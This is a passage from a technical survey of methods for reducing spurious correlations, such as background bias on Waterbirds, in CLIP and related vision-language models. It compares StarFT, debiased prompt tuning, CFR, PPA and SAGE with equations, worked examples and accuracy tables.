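The pacifier is the main example outside Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on two classes the model tended to confuse, pacifiers and water bottles. Their method raised worst-group accuracy from 30.8% to 96.2%, but ERM also reached 96.2%, and ordinary contrastive fine-tuning reached 91.7%. The test set has only 50 images per class, and 30.8% and 96.2% match 8 and 25 correct images out of 26, so one image changes that accuracy by almost four points. Here too, the methods differed more clearly in worst-group AIoU, which was 0.645 for their method, 0.571 for ordinary contrastive fine-tuning and 0.454 for ERM.

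The size of the original accuracy gap between pacifier images with and without babies is uncertain because the paper gives three figures for it: 69.1 and 69.2 points in the text, and 62.1 in the table of discovered correlations. The table's figure may be lower because Yang and colleagues searched for correlations in the training images, while the 69.2 is for validation images. That would not explain the 69.1, which appears in their description of the search.

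The method failed on can openers. Training lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 68.0% with the language loss and to 72.0% with the image loss. ERM and ordinary contrastive fine-tuning also lowered it to 68.0%, and only group DRO raised it, to 76.0%. Yang and colleagues blame the many different designs of can opener, the small number of examples of each, and the metal parts that make openers resemble cans. If the metal parts are responsible, it may be impossible to separate the spurious feature cleanly from the object, however it is described. Later work on image regions used the method as a baseline, and Varma and colleagues report outperforming it.

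### StarFT: keeping the original response to backgrounds

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) take a more conservative approach in *StarFT*. They assume that the pre-trained model handles backgrounds better than a fine-tuned one would, and try to stop fine-tuning from making it worse at this. Their evidence was that ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on ImageNet, without any Waterbirds images, made CLIP 4.4 points less accurate on waterbirds on land and 4.9 points less accurate on landbirds on water, while accuracy on the two common groups rose by less than a point.

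Instead of searching the data for attributes, they get them from a language model:

1. They ask GPT-3.5 to list possible spurious correlations in classifying natural images. It returns general categories such as background, texture and resolution.
2. For each category they request 20 keywords, three times over, and remove duplicates.
3. They have the language model turn the keywords into phrases to attach to a caption, such as "in the snow" or "surrounded by flowers".
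4. During training, they add a randomly chosen phrase to each caption. "A photo of a husky" might become "a photo of a husky on the beach".
5. They compute how similar each image is to the altered captions of the *other* classes, once with the model in training and once with the original CLIP, and penalise any difference.

For image $i$, let $x_i$ be its embedding, $s_j$ the embedding of the $j$-th altered caption and $c(i)$ the class of the image. The similarities become probabilities over all captions from other classes:

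$$[q_i]_j=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{j':\,c(j')\neq c(i)}e^{x_i\cdot s_{j'}/\tau}}$$

With $\tilde q_i$ for the same probabilities from the original CLIP, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j[\tilde q_i]_j\log\frac{[\tilde q_i]_j}{[q_i]_j}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose the batch contains an image of a husky in snow and the caption "a photo of a tractor in the snow". If fine-tuning makes the model more sensitive to snow, this caption becomes more probable for the image than it was under the original model, and the penalty grows. The strength $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 for ImageNet and 0.1 for smaller datasets. It declines steadily to zero or near zero during training, which helps preserve accuracy on the training task.

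Leaving out captions for the image's own class matters when the original model is poor at the task. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies only 8.7% of images in iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, so copying its confidence about the correct class would hold back learning. Excluding these captions raised accuracy on images from cameras not in the training data from 35.0% to 37.1%.

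Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a mid-sized Vision Transformer CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on Waterbirds without any further training. Worst-group accuracy was 40.2%, compared with 25.9% for the original CLIP, 21.5% for ordinary contrastive fine-tuning and 27.1% for the best competing methods. Average accuracy rose from 87.1% to 90.1%. The 40.2% is still worse than guessing between two classes, and it is not comparable with the figures near 90% from models trained on Waterbirds. The 14-point gain over the original CLIP is a little surprising, since it is not obvious why a penalty for departing from that model would improve worst-group accuracy.

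The words themselves may contribute less than the name of the method suggests. Kim and colleagues tested each component on four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renderings. (These runs come before they exclude captions from the image's own class or let $\lambda$ decline.)

| Captions in the penalty | ImageNet accuracy | Average on the four variants |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.6% | 60.6% |
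| Unaltered captions | 80.4% | 63.2% |
| Captions with random words added | 82.3% | 63.8% |
| Captions with spurious descriptions added | 82.7% | 64.2% |

The penalty for departing from the original CLIP on unaltered captions accounts for 2.6 of the 3.6 points gained on the variants. Adding random words to the captions contributes another 0.6, and using meaningful descriptions instead contributes the remaining 0.4. The altered captions help more on ImageNet itself, where they recover accuracy lost to the penalty, but random words account for most of that recovery too. The choice of attribute also makes little difference, since phrases about backgrounds, textures and resolution all gave averages between 64.4% and 64.7%. Kim and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for Waterbirds, so the descriptions may matter more for worst-group accuracy than they do here.

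StarFT trains both encoders. It needs class labels to build the captions, but uses no attribute or group labels for training or model selection. It also keeps the shared embedding space usable for zero-shot classification. On four other image datasets, zero-shot accuracy averaged 87.3% after fine-tuning with StarFT, compared with 86.7% for the original CLIP and 85.0% after ordinary contrastive fine-tuning.

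### Debiased prompt tuning: letting CLIP label the groups

The most direct way to use the spurious attribute's name is to have CLIP fill in the missing annotations. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, then give the rare groups more weight. Training changes only the learned vectors in the text prompt (six for Waterbirds) and leaves both encoders frozen.

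1. The user names the values of the spurious attribute and writes a sentence for each, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water".
2. CLIP assigns every image to the closest sentence. This pseudo-label, together with the known class label, puts the image in a group.
3. Each group $g$ gets a weight that depends on its size $N_g$ and on $\bar p_g$, the average probability the model currently gives to the correct class in that group:

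$$\hat w_g\propto\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big]$$

4. To keep a large class from dominating, the weights within each class are rescaled so that every class has the same total:

$$\hat w_g\leftarrow\frac{\hat w_g}{\sum_{k}\hat w_k N_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the groups of the same class.

5. The weights change gradually, with each batch moving them 30% of the way to their new values. The loss of each image counts in proportion to the weight of its group.

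With $\eta=0$, the method balances the groups within each class. Larger values give more weight to groups on which the model does badly. Suppose $\eta$ is 5 and the model gives the correct class an average probability of 0.4 for waterbirds on land and 0.9 for waterbirds on water. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the waterbirds, but they would carry 92% of the class's weight. Jiang and colleagues found that values of $\eta$ between 5 and 10 worked well.

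On Waterbirds, Jiang and colleagues' method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.5% with a large Vision Transformer CLIP, compared with 43.2% without training and 58.4% with ordinary prompt tuning. Group DRO, with true group labels for both training and validation, reached 87.4%. With a ResNet-50 CLIP, Jiang and colleagues' method reached 81.2% and ordinary prompt tuning 49.1%. The gain over prompt tuning is therefore large on both models, unlike that of Yang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their method significantly outperforms earlier ones that use group labels for validation, because one of those reached 88.2% on Waterbirds with the larger model.

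In the group where CLIP did worst, its pseudo-labels gave the correct background for only 72.0% of Waterbirds images. If that group were landbirds on land, about 980 images would be mislabeled as landbirds on water, a group that really has only 184 images. Even so, training with the true labels raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points, to 87.1%. Group DRO had also tolerated rough groups in the experiment with lipstick labels. But clusters of the embeddings were too inaccurate, identifying only 17.9% of backgrounds in their worst group and leading to a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%.

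Jiang and colleagues stored all image embeddings in advance, so training on Waterbirds took about five minutes, compared with 30 minutes for contrastive adapters. The method also improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary prompt tuning on other image-text models, from 45.5% to 83.1% on BLIP and from 26.3% to 76.7% on ALIGN.

All three methods require class labels for the training images, so none of them directly suits a collection with only free-text captions. They differ in the other labels they use:

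| Method | Who names the attribute | Attribute labels on training images | Group labels to choose the model | What trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, language loss | a detector, then a person | none | true labels | projection layers |
| Yang and colleagues, image loss | a detector, then a person | yes | true labels | projection layers |
| StarFT | a language model | none | none | both encoders |
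| Debiased prompt tuning | the user | pseudo-labels from CLIP | pseudo-labels from CLIP | prompt vectors |

### When nobody can name the attribute

Users of debiased prompt tuning have to know in advance what misleads the model. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that the method mainly suits fairness problems, where the sensitive attributes are known, and fields where experts can identify the misleading attributes. Yang and colleagues' detector searches more widely, but it can only find objects on its list.

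A language model can suggest attributes without seeing any data, but some of them will be irrelevant. StarFT used the same background phrases on every dataset. One of them, "surrounded by butterflies", would be unsuitable for a model that has to recognise butterflies. Others, such as "in the mountains" and "during sunset", can hardly describe what misleads a classifier on satellite photographs. On that dataset, StarFT's accuracy on images from other places and times was 41.0%, compared with 40.1% for ordinary contrastive fine-tuning.

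Related methods use no task images and rely even more on words. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) tunes the prompt on sentences from a language model, which can write about waterbirds on land as often as on water. According to the paper, this may lead to overfitting. *PRISM* (2025) uses a language model to find correlations and then applies a projection to the embeddings, on the hypothesis that biases in the images also show up in the text. *SAGE* (2025) looks for better prompts without any task data, and notes that an earlier method based on pseudo-labels depended on explicit information about the attribute. Sensitivity to wording remains a problem, and *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026), which rescales the similarities between images and text, ends by calling for methods that depend less on prompt design.

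### Does the model connect the name to the right pixels?

Even a correct name is useful only if the model has learned what it refers to. Yang and colleagues expect CLIP to have learned common words such as "baby", "water" and "land", but not necessarily the vocabulary of a specialised field.

There is fairly good evidence that words like "land" and "water" identify the right part of CLIP's embedding for backgrounds like those in Waterbirds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's image embeddings into 50 components, compares them with text descriptions of birds and backgrounds, and removes those that match the backgrounds. This improved zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) instead switches off directions in CLIP's weights that correspond to background words, and also reports better worst-group accuracy.

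There is also some evidence about location within the image. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) divides each photograph of a bird into a grid of 49 patches and uses a ResNet-50 CLIP to measure how strongly each patch matches a concept. Concepts that support the prediction fell consistently on the bird, according to hand-drawn masks, while concepts that count against it showed almost no overlap with the bird. The photographs come from the collection that supplied the birds for Waterbirds. However, the experiment tested descriptions of the bird, and a spurious attribute is usually elsewhere in the picture.

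CLIP does worse when a word could apply to more than one part of the image. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested it on images with a coloured background and a colourless (grey, black or white) object. With a single colour label for the whole image, CLIP chose the background colour 99.7% of the time. When the text referred specifically to the object, CLIP still failed to connect a colour word to the colourless part. It assigned colours correctly when object and background were both coloured or both colourless. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) compared heat maps for phrases such as "red object" and "small object" with the objects' true outlines, and found CLIP good at colour, limited on shape and material, and weak on size and position. A description such as "the small metal marker on the left" would therefore be a poor basis for any of these methods.

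How much this matters depends on how the method uses the words. Debiased prompt tuning only requires CLIP to detect whether an image contains water, which it can do without locating the water. But if CLIP associates ducks with water, it may infer water from the duck itself and label a duck in a forest as "on water". The group that most needs extra weight then loses one of its few members. Suppressing the named attribute inside the embeddings carries a different risk. If CLIP ties the word to both the object and its surroundings, suppression could remove useful information about the object. For rare or specialised attributes that CLIP cannot recognise from their names, Yang and colleagues recommend their spurious image loss, which requires someone to label the attribute in every training image.

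## 2024 to 2026: Inferring groups from the model's own embeddings

Someone has to know what the spurious attribute is to describe it in words. Several newer methods instead look for the rare groups in the image embeddings. Most build on Just Train Twice's idea of using the errors of a biased first classifier to find these groups. The user has to supply class labels for the training images but doesn't have to suspect that a particular attribute, such as the background, is spurious.

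### Contrastive feature recalibration

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) begins by plotting CLIP's embeddings of Waterbirds in two dimensions. The images separated more clearly by background than by bird type, both before fine-tuning and after ERM. Such plots can distort distances, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the low worst-group accuracy of both models.

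Their method, contrastive feature recalibration (CFR), trains only the projection layer between the image encoder and the shared embedding space:

1. Train the projection layer on class labels with cross-entropy, which is ordinary ERM.
2. Collect the training images that the resulting model gets wrong. These form the calibration set. (The paper's introduction describes them as errors of pre-trained CLIP, but the method section and appendix include this first round of training.)
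3. For each image in the set, called the anchor, draw 16 positives at random from the images of the same class that the model got right. Add the class centroid, a running average of such positives.
4. Draw 16 negatives from the other classes, whether or not the model got them right.
5. Train the projection layer further, so that the anchor moves towards its positives and away from its negatives.

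With $a$ for the new embedding of the anchor, $P$ for the positives, $c_y$ for the centroid of class $y$ and $N$ for the negatives, the loss for one anchor is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P\cup\{c_y\}}\log\frac{e^{a\cdot p/\tau}}{e^{a\cdot p/\tau}+\sum_{q\in N}e^{a\cdot q/\tau}}$$

Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on land. Its positives will mostly be waterbirds on water, because those are the waterbirds that a biased model classifies correctly. About 15 of its 16 negatives will be landbirds on land, because 95% of landbirds appear on land. The anchor shares its background with the negatives and its bird type with the positives, so the projection layer can lower the loss by giving the background less weight.

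A second loss covers the whole training set, since the calibration set may be small enough to overfit. It raises the cosine similarity between images of the same class and lowers it between images of different classes. Without this loss, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 76.9% to 69.7%. Leaving out the centroid lowered accuracy to 73.1%. Choosing the nearest negatives instead of random ones made almost no difference (76.6%). Both losses compare images only with other images, so neither directly keeps an image close to the embedding of its class name.

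CFR reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 45.6% for ERM on the same layer, but average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 77.6%. With the larger Vision Transformer, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.9% to 88.2%, while the average fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%. But Yang and colleagues had already reached worst-group accuracies of 77.1% and 89.7% on the two models with ordinary contrastive fine-tuning of the projection layers. You and colleagues say that they follow the same setup but do not include this baseline, so there is little evidence on Waterbirds that the calibration set adds anything.

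They also tested CFR on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which the task is to recognise scans with no sign of illness and the groups depend on the patient's race and gender. With the Vision Transformer, worst-group accuracy rose from 14.1% to 64.1%, while average accuracy fell from 90.5% to 73.5%. In all these experiments, they kept the version of the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so their method still needs group labels for model selection, though not for training.

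### Project-Probe-Aggregate: hiding the class to expose the background

The errors of an ERM model don't reliably identify the rare groups if the model has also learned something about birds. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA; Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes CLIP's class information before training the biased classifier. The whole method works on image embeddings from a frozen encoder.

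Let $Z$ be the matrix whose $K$ rows are the text embeddings of the class names, and $x$ an image embedding. The projection

$$\Pi=I-Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

removes from $x$ everything that lies along the class names. Every class name then has an inner product of zero with $\Pi x$, so zero-shot classification would produce a tie. A linear classifier trained on $\Pi x$ has to find some other way to predict the class, and in Waterbirds the background is available. The loss also corrects for unequal class sizes, so that the classifier doesn't simply favour landbirds.

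A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the first coordinate of an embedding be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the second be 1 for water and −1 for land. Two dimensions leave room to remove only one direction, so use the direction from "landbird" to "waterbird", written $z$. (The real method removes one direction per class from an embedding with hundreds of dimensions.) If $z$ were $(1,0)$, the projection would remove the bird and leave exactly the background. CLIP's class names probably carry some of the background too, so suppose instead that $z=(0.8,\,0.6)$. Then

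$$\Pi=I-zz^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&-0.48\\-0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

and every projected image lies along the single direction $(-0.6,\,0.8)$:

| Group | Embedding | After projection | Position along $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ | Biased prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | (0.84, −1.12) | −1.4 | landbird (wrong) |
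| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | (−0.84, 1.12) | 1.4 | waterbird (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | (0.12, −0.16) | −0.2 | landbird |

When 95% of each class appears on its usual background, the best linear classifier labels positive positions "waterbird" and negative ones "landbird". It gets both common groups right and both rare groups wrong, as the next step requires.

The same example shows how the method can fail. If $z$ is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, so that the class names point more towards the background than towards the bird, the projection mostly removes the background. The four positions become −0.2, −1.4, 1.4 and 0.2 in the order of the table. A classifier can then classify all four groups correctly by answering "waterbird" for negative positions, so there are no errors to collect.

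Zhu and colleagues support the projection with a result about linear regression. Let $\gamma$ be the weight a regression gives to the spurious feature $s$ when all the class features are available, and $\gamma'$ its weight after the projection removes some of them. Then

$$\gamma'=\gamma+\frac{r_s\cdot r_o}{r_s\cdot r_s}$$

where $r_s$ is the part of $s$ that the remaining class features cannot account for, and $r_o$ is the same for the contribution of the removed features. The weight grows if the two are positively correlated, as "water" and "waterbird" are. But the result assumes that the spurious feature is a separate variable that the projection leaves alone. In practice PPA projects the entire embedding, including the background, so the failure in the example remains possible.

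With a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the biased classifier misclassified 80.4% of the worst group, or 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land. These made up 44.3% of the images it flagged. Just Train Twice reached 78.6% and 24.1% on the same embeddings, so the biased classifier improves on it mainly by flagging fewer images from other groups.

### Training on the inferred groups and merging the weights

Each class now has two inferred groups, the images that the biased classifier got right and those it got wrong. PPA trains a new linear classifier on the full, unprojected embeddings to predict which of these $2K$ groups an image belongs to. With $h_g(x)$ for the score of group $g$, $\hat g$ for the inferred group and $\hat\beta_g$ for the share of training images in group $g$, the loss is

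$$-\log\frac{\exp\big[h_{\hat g}(x)+\alpha\ln\hat\beta_{\hat g}\big]}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big[h_{g'}(x)+\alpha\ln\hat\beta_{g'}\big]}$$

where $\alpha$ is a strength setting close to 1. The logarithms correct for the sizes of the groups. If the inferred groups matched the true ones, landbirds on land would get an offset of −0.32 and waterbirds on land one of −4.45. To predict the rare group correctly during training, the classifier has to overcome this handicap with a higher score of its own. At test time the offsets disappear and the higher score remains.

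The last step adds up the weight vectors of the groups in each class, giving an ordinary classifier with one vector $w_y$ per class:

$$w_y=\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}(y)}w_g$$

In the two-dimensional example, the weights might be $(1,1)$ for waterbirds on water and $(1,-1)$ for waterbirds on land. Their sum is $(2,0)$, so the background has zero weight.

Zhu and colleagues' proof that this classifier minimises the error averaged equally over groups contains a mistake. The optimal rule divides each group's probability by the group's share, then adds up the results within each class. In terms of scores, it compares the sums of $\exp(h_g-\ln\beta_g)$. The proof replaces each exponential with its exponent, as if the two were proportional. Suppose all groups are equally common, and an image has probabilities of 0.58 and 0.02 for the two waterbird groups and 0.20 for each of the two landbird groups.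 The optimal answer is "waterbird", with 0.60 against 0.40. Adding the logarithms gives −4.46 for waterbirds and −3.22 for landbirds, so the merged classifier would answer "landbird". Merging may still work well in practice, especially if the background affects both classes' scores similarly and so cancels out.

The experiments support the method better than the proof does. Without the correction for group size, PPA's worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50 dropped from 84.3% to 54.4% on Waterbirds and from 91.1% to 29.4% on CelebA. Without the projection, it dropped to 81.6% and 70.0%. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 instead of tuning it lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and did not change it on CelebA.

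### How errors in the inferred groups affect PPA

To test how much PPA depends on correct groups, Zhu and colleagues gave a randomly chosen share of the training images random group labels within their classes. They report that worst-group accuracy stayed high when the share was below 10%.

This is a harder test than it sounds. If the inferred groups had matched the true ones, relabelling 10% of the images would move about 53 waterbirds on water into the group of 56 waterbirds on land, and roughly half of that group would then be mislabelled. But these errors are random, which makes them easier to average out than the systematic errors of a biased classifier, which may consistently miss one kind of image.

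Using the true groups instead of the inferred ones raised PPA's worst-group accuracy from 84.3% to 86.8% on Waterbirds, from 91.1% to 91.5% on CelebA and from 90.8% to 91.3% on MetaShift, a dataset of cat and dog images in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Better group inference would therefore improve PPA by at most a few points on these datasets. Debiased prompt tuning with inferred groups had also come close to the accuracy it reached with true group labels.

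The table compares methods on the same CLIP ResNet-50. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Labels for training | Labels for choosing the model | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, from Zhu and colleagues | none | none | 54.2 / 92.4 | 55.0 / 88.0 | 86.2 / 95.4 |
| ERM on a linear classifier, from Zhu and colleagues | class | class and group | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 75.4 / 94.4 |
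| ERM on the projection layer, from You and colleagues | class | class and group | 45.6 / 94.1 | 52.8 / 93.9 | 73.9 / 90.1 |
| CFR | class | class and group | 76.9 / 77.6 | 73.7 / 81.1 | 81.5 / 89.5 |
| PPA | class | class and group | 84.3 / 88.3 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 90.8 / 94.7 |
| Group DRO, from You and colleagues | class and group | class and group | 75.1 / 83.8 | 84.1 / 89.5 | 83.2 / 87.3 |

The averages are only roughly comparable because Zhu and colleagues describe theirs as in-distribution accuracy, while You and colleagues describe theirs as an average over classes. The Vision Transformer results are missing because CFR used a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images, but Zhu and colleagues list CFR's 88.2% on Waterbirds next to their own 87.2% under the plain ViT-L/14.

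PPA is clearly ahead of CFR on the ResNet-50, but the size of its lead over other methods depends on which paper's results are used. Contrastive adapters have a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% on Waterbirds in one paper's table and 69.9% in the other's. If the higher figure is right, PPA improves on them by less than a point. The linear ERM baseline is also unusually weak. In the same paper, ERM reached 61.7% on Waterbirds when used to train a text prompt instead of a linear classifier, and PPA reached 83.0% with that setup. That 21-point gain over ERM is probably a fairer estimate than the 76 points in the table.

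PPA can only remove class information from the embeddings if the text encoder captures the meaning of the class names. Zhu and colleagues give X-rays of a specific illness as a case where it may not.

### Dual-branch debiasing with a diffusion model

PPA's groups record only whether a biased classifier was right or wrong, not what misled it. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) tries to label the misleading attribute itself. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to reconstruct images by removing noise from them. An encoder first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called concepts, which guide the diffusion model's reconstruction. Training encourages each concept to capture a different feature of the image, such as hair colour or face shape.

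The next steps find the concepts that seem to mislead a classifier:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from all the concepts together.
2. In each class, keep the images about which this classifier is most confident, on the theory that confident predictions rely on easy, misleading cues.
3. Average the features of each concept over these images. With $\bar E_{c,k}$ for the average of concept $k$ in class $c$, and $\Delta W_k$ for the difference between the classifier's weights on that concept for the two classes, compute the score $r_{c,k}=|\bar E_{c,k}\cdot\Delta W_k|$.
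4. Take the concepts that score highest in both classes, and use their combined value to give every image one of two attribute labels.

This procedure does not distinguish between spurious and genuine features that are easy to learn. If the type of bird were the easiest feature to learn, its concept could score highest and be wrongly selected as the spurious attribute.

The labels then guide two copies of a frozen Vision Transformer, each with its own learned prompt vectors. One branch predicts the class and the other predicts the attribute. Let $W^y$ and $W^a$ be their classifier weights, and let $P(W)$ be the projection that removes every direction used by $W$. Before each branch makes its prediction, the method projects the features $h^y$ and $h^a$ to

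$$\tilde h^{y}=P(W^a)\,h^y,\qquad \tilde h^{a}=P(W^y)\,h^a$$

The class branch thus loses the directions that currently predict the attribute, and the attribute branch loses those that predict the class. PPA removes class information once, to find the groups, whereas this method updates the removal during training and also uses it to shape the final classifier. Both branches use group DRO over the four combinations of class and inferred attribute, along with a second set of groups from XRM, an earlier group-discovery method.

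Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Parts in use | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Diffusion labels | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% |
| XRM labels | 86.3% | 84.6% | 74.9% |
| Both sets of labels | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Diffusion labels and two branches | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% |
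| Everything | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% |

The diffusion model alone is about as useful as XRM. Combining the two sets of labels helps on CelebA and MetaShift but barely on Waterbirds. With both sets of labels, the two branches add 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 2.9 on CelebA, but with diffusion labels alone they reduce accuracy on Waterbirds and MetaShift. Projecting out the wrong directions can presumably remove useful information, so this part of the method needs fairly good labels. With true attribute labels and without XRM, the two branches reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 83.3% for the diffusion labels.

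On CelebA, the diffusion labels gave the correct gender for only 50.3% of the blond men in the training set, no better than guessing, but for at least 79.7% of every other group. Worst-group accuracy was still close to that with true labels (88.7% against 89.8%), which again suggests that rough group labels can be good enough.

The comparison with PPA is less informative because the methods use different backbones. Zhao and colleagues use a ViT-B/16 with no text encoder and don't specify its pre-training. Their results table compares their method with PPA's Waterbirds result from a ViT-L/14 and PPA's CelebA result from a ResNet-50. They say their method tunes at most 0.22% of the model's parameters, but that figure excludes the diffusion model that users have to train first. Like the other methods, it uses class labels for training and validation group labels to choose the model.

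### Choosing prompts or averaging embeddings, with no training

If frozen embeddings contain enough information to separate birds from backgrounds, it might be possible to use it without training anything. *SAGE* does this by choosing different prompts for each image. Given a set of templates such as "a photo of a {label}", it computes the cosine similarity between image $n$ and every class name in every template. The separation score of template $j$ is the gap between the most and least similar class:

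$$\sigma_{nj}=\max_i\cos(v_n,u_{ij})-\min_i\cos(v_n,u_{ij})$$

where $v_n$ is the image embedding and $u_{ij}$ the text embedding of class $i$ in template $j$. The method keeps the $K$ templates with the largest gaps and averages their similarities to classify the image. It uses no class labels, group labels or names of spurious attributes.

The theory behind this choice is weak. *SAGE* argues that a biased prompt gives both classes similar probabilities, while a better prompt separates them. But its proof that bias leads to wrong answers assumes that the correct class has a probability near zero, which means the classes are widely separated. The score doesn't measure whether the leading class is correct. Suppose one template gives a waterbird on land similarities of 0.22 to "waterbird" and 0.27 to "landbird", and another gives 0.25 and 0.24. The first template has the larger gap but predicts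 the wrong class.

Still, choosing prompts this way often helped. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.5% to 46.0% with a ViT-B/32 and from 27.6% to 47.8% with a ViT-L/14. It hardly changed with a ResNet-50 (41.0% to 41.3%), and it fell from 50.0% to 47.0% with ALIGN. The average over five models rose from 36.7% to 44.9%. TIE\*, a competing method that requires the name of the spurious attribute, averaged 38.4%.

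*Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti et al., October 2026) averages image embeddings instead of searching for prompts. A primitive is a vector that stands for one object or attribute, such as "banana" or "sliced". The simplest kind is the average embedding of all the images with that label. CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere, and an ordinary average would fall inside it, so the paper uses the point on the sphere with the smallest total squared distance to the image embeddings, measured along the surface.

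Another kind of primitive works in a flat space that touches the sphere at the average of the whole dataset. With $t_i$ for the position of image $i$ in this space, the primitive for concept $c$ is

$$v_c=\frac{\sum_{i\in S_c}w_i\,t_i}{\sum_{i\in S_c}w_i}$$

where $S_c$ contains the images labelled with $c$. The weight $w_i$ is larger for images that closely match a text naming both their object and their attribute.

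Vaish and colleagues classify birds by comparing each image with the object primitives and ignoring the background primitives. They report a substantial and consistent increase in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. They also found such primitives in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, so the structure does not seem to depend on learning from language.

Neither the simple average nor the weighted version needs training, but the simple average requires an object label for each image, and the weighted version requires an attribute label too. An average over skewed data can also encode the background. In the two-dimensional example, the average waterbird is at $(1,\,0.9)$ and the average landbird at $(-1,\,-0.9)$ when 95% of each are on their usual background. A waterbird on land, at $(1,-1)$, has inner products of 0.1 and −0.1 with these averages, so it is classified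 correctly by a small margin. If the background coordinate were twice as large, the inner products would be −2.6 and 2.6, and the waterbird would be misclassified.

### How much fine-tuning adds

The results for PPA and *SAGE* share two backbones and two datasets, so they allow a direct comparison of training a small classifier with training nothing. Each cell again shows worst-group and average accuracy in percent.

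| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, from Zhu and colleagues | 54.2 / 92.4 | 55.0 / 88.0 | 26.5 / 88.2 | 27.0 / 85.9 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, from *SAGE* | 41.0 / 88.7 | 75.2 / 81.6 | 27.6 / 88.6 | 74.0 / 80.5 |
| Prompt choice, from *SAGE* | 41.3 / 91.5 | 77.5 / 82.2 | 47.8 / 90.2 | 83.9 / 85.7 |
| PPA | 84.3 / 88.3 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 |

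On Waterbirds, PPA's advantage is about 40 points on both backbones, which is far too large for the baseline to explain. On CelebA with the ViT-L/14, the two papers report 27.0% and 74.0% for what should be the same model before fine-tuning. The most likely reason is the wording of the prompts, since Zhu and colleagues raised their own figure from 27.0% to 66.9% by adding "man" or "woman" to the prompt. Fine-tuning therefore adds 63 points measured from the first figure, 16 measured from the second, and 6.5 if one chooses prompts for each image.

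Zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 left little room for improvement on MetaShift. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 81.5% for CFR and 90.8% for PPA. The smallest test group has only 65 images, and PPA's lead over zero-shot CLIP is consistent with a difference of three images in that group (59 correct versus 56).

Fine-tuning more of the network did not help either. When Zhu and colleagues used PPA to train the whole model instead of a linear classifier, worst-group accuracy with the ResNet-50 was 83.7% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 89.5% on MetaShift, all within 1.3 points of the linear version. For these datasets, the frozen embeddings already contain most of the information needed for classification.

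All these gains from PPA depend on using group labels to choose the model, except on BAR, a set of photographs of six actions that each usually happen in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock walls. BAR has no validation set, so Zhu and colleagues used the model from the end of training. With the ResNet-50, PPA reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 74.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 54.9% for ERM, which doesn't use inferred groups. With the ViT-L/14, the figures were 91.5%, 81.7% and 89.0%, respectively.

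## 2024: Finding the image regions behind a model's errors

When a method finds groups of misclassified images, someone still has to work out what the images in each group have in common. This is hard when what they share is the absence of a feature. If a model relies on flowers to recognise butterflies, the butterflies it misses may sit on leaves, hands or gravel, and nothing in those pictures suggests flowers. RaVL (Varma et al., NeurIPS 2024) looks for the misleading feature itself. It cuts images into regions, groups similar-looking regions, and tests whether each group leads the model to wrong answers. It then uses the results to fine-tune the model again.

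### From images to clusters of regions

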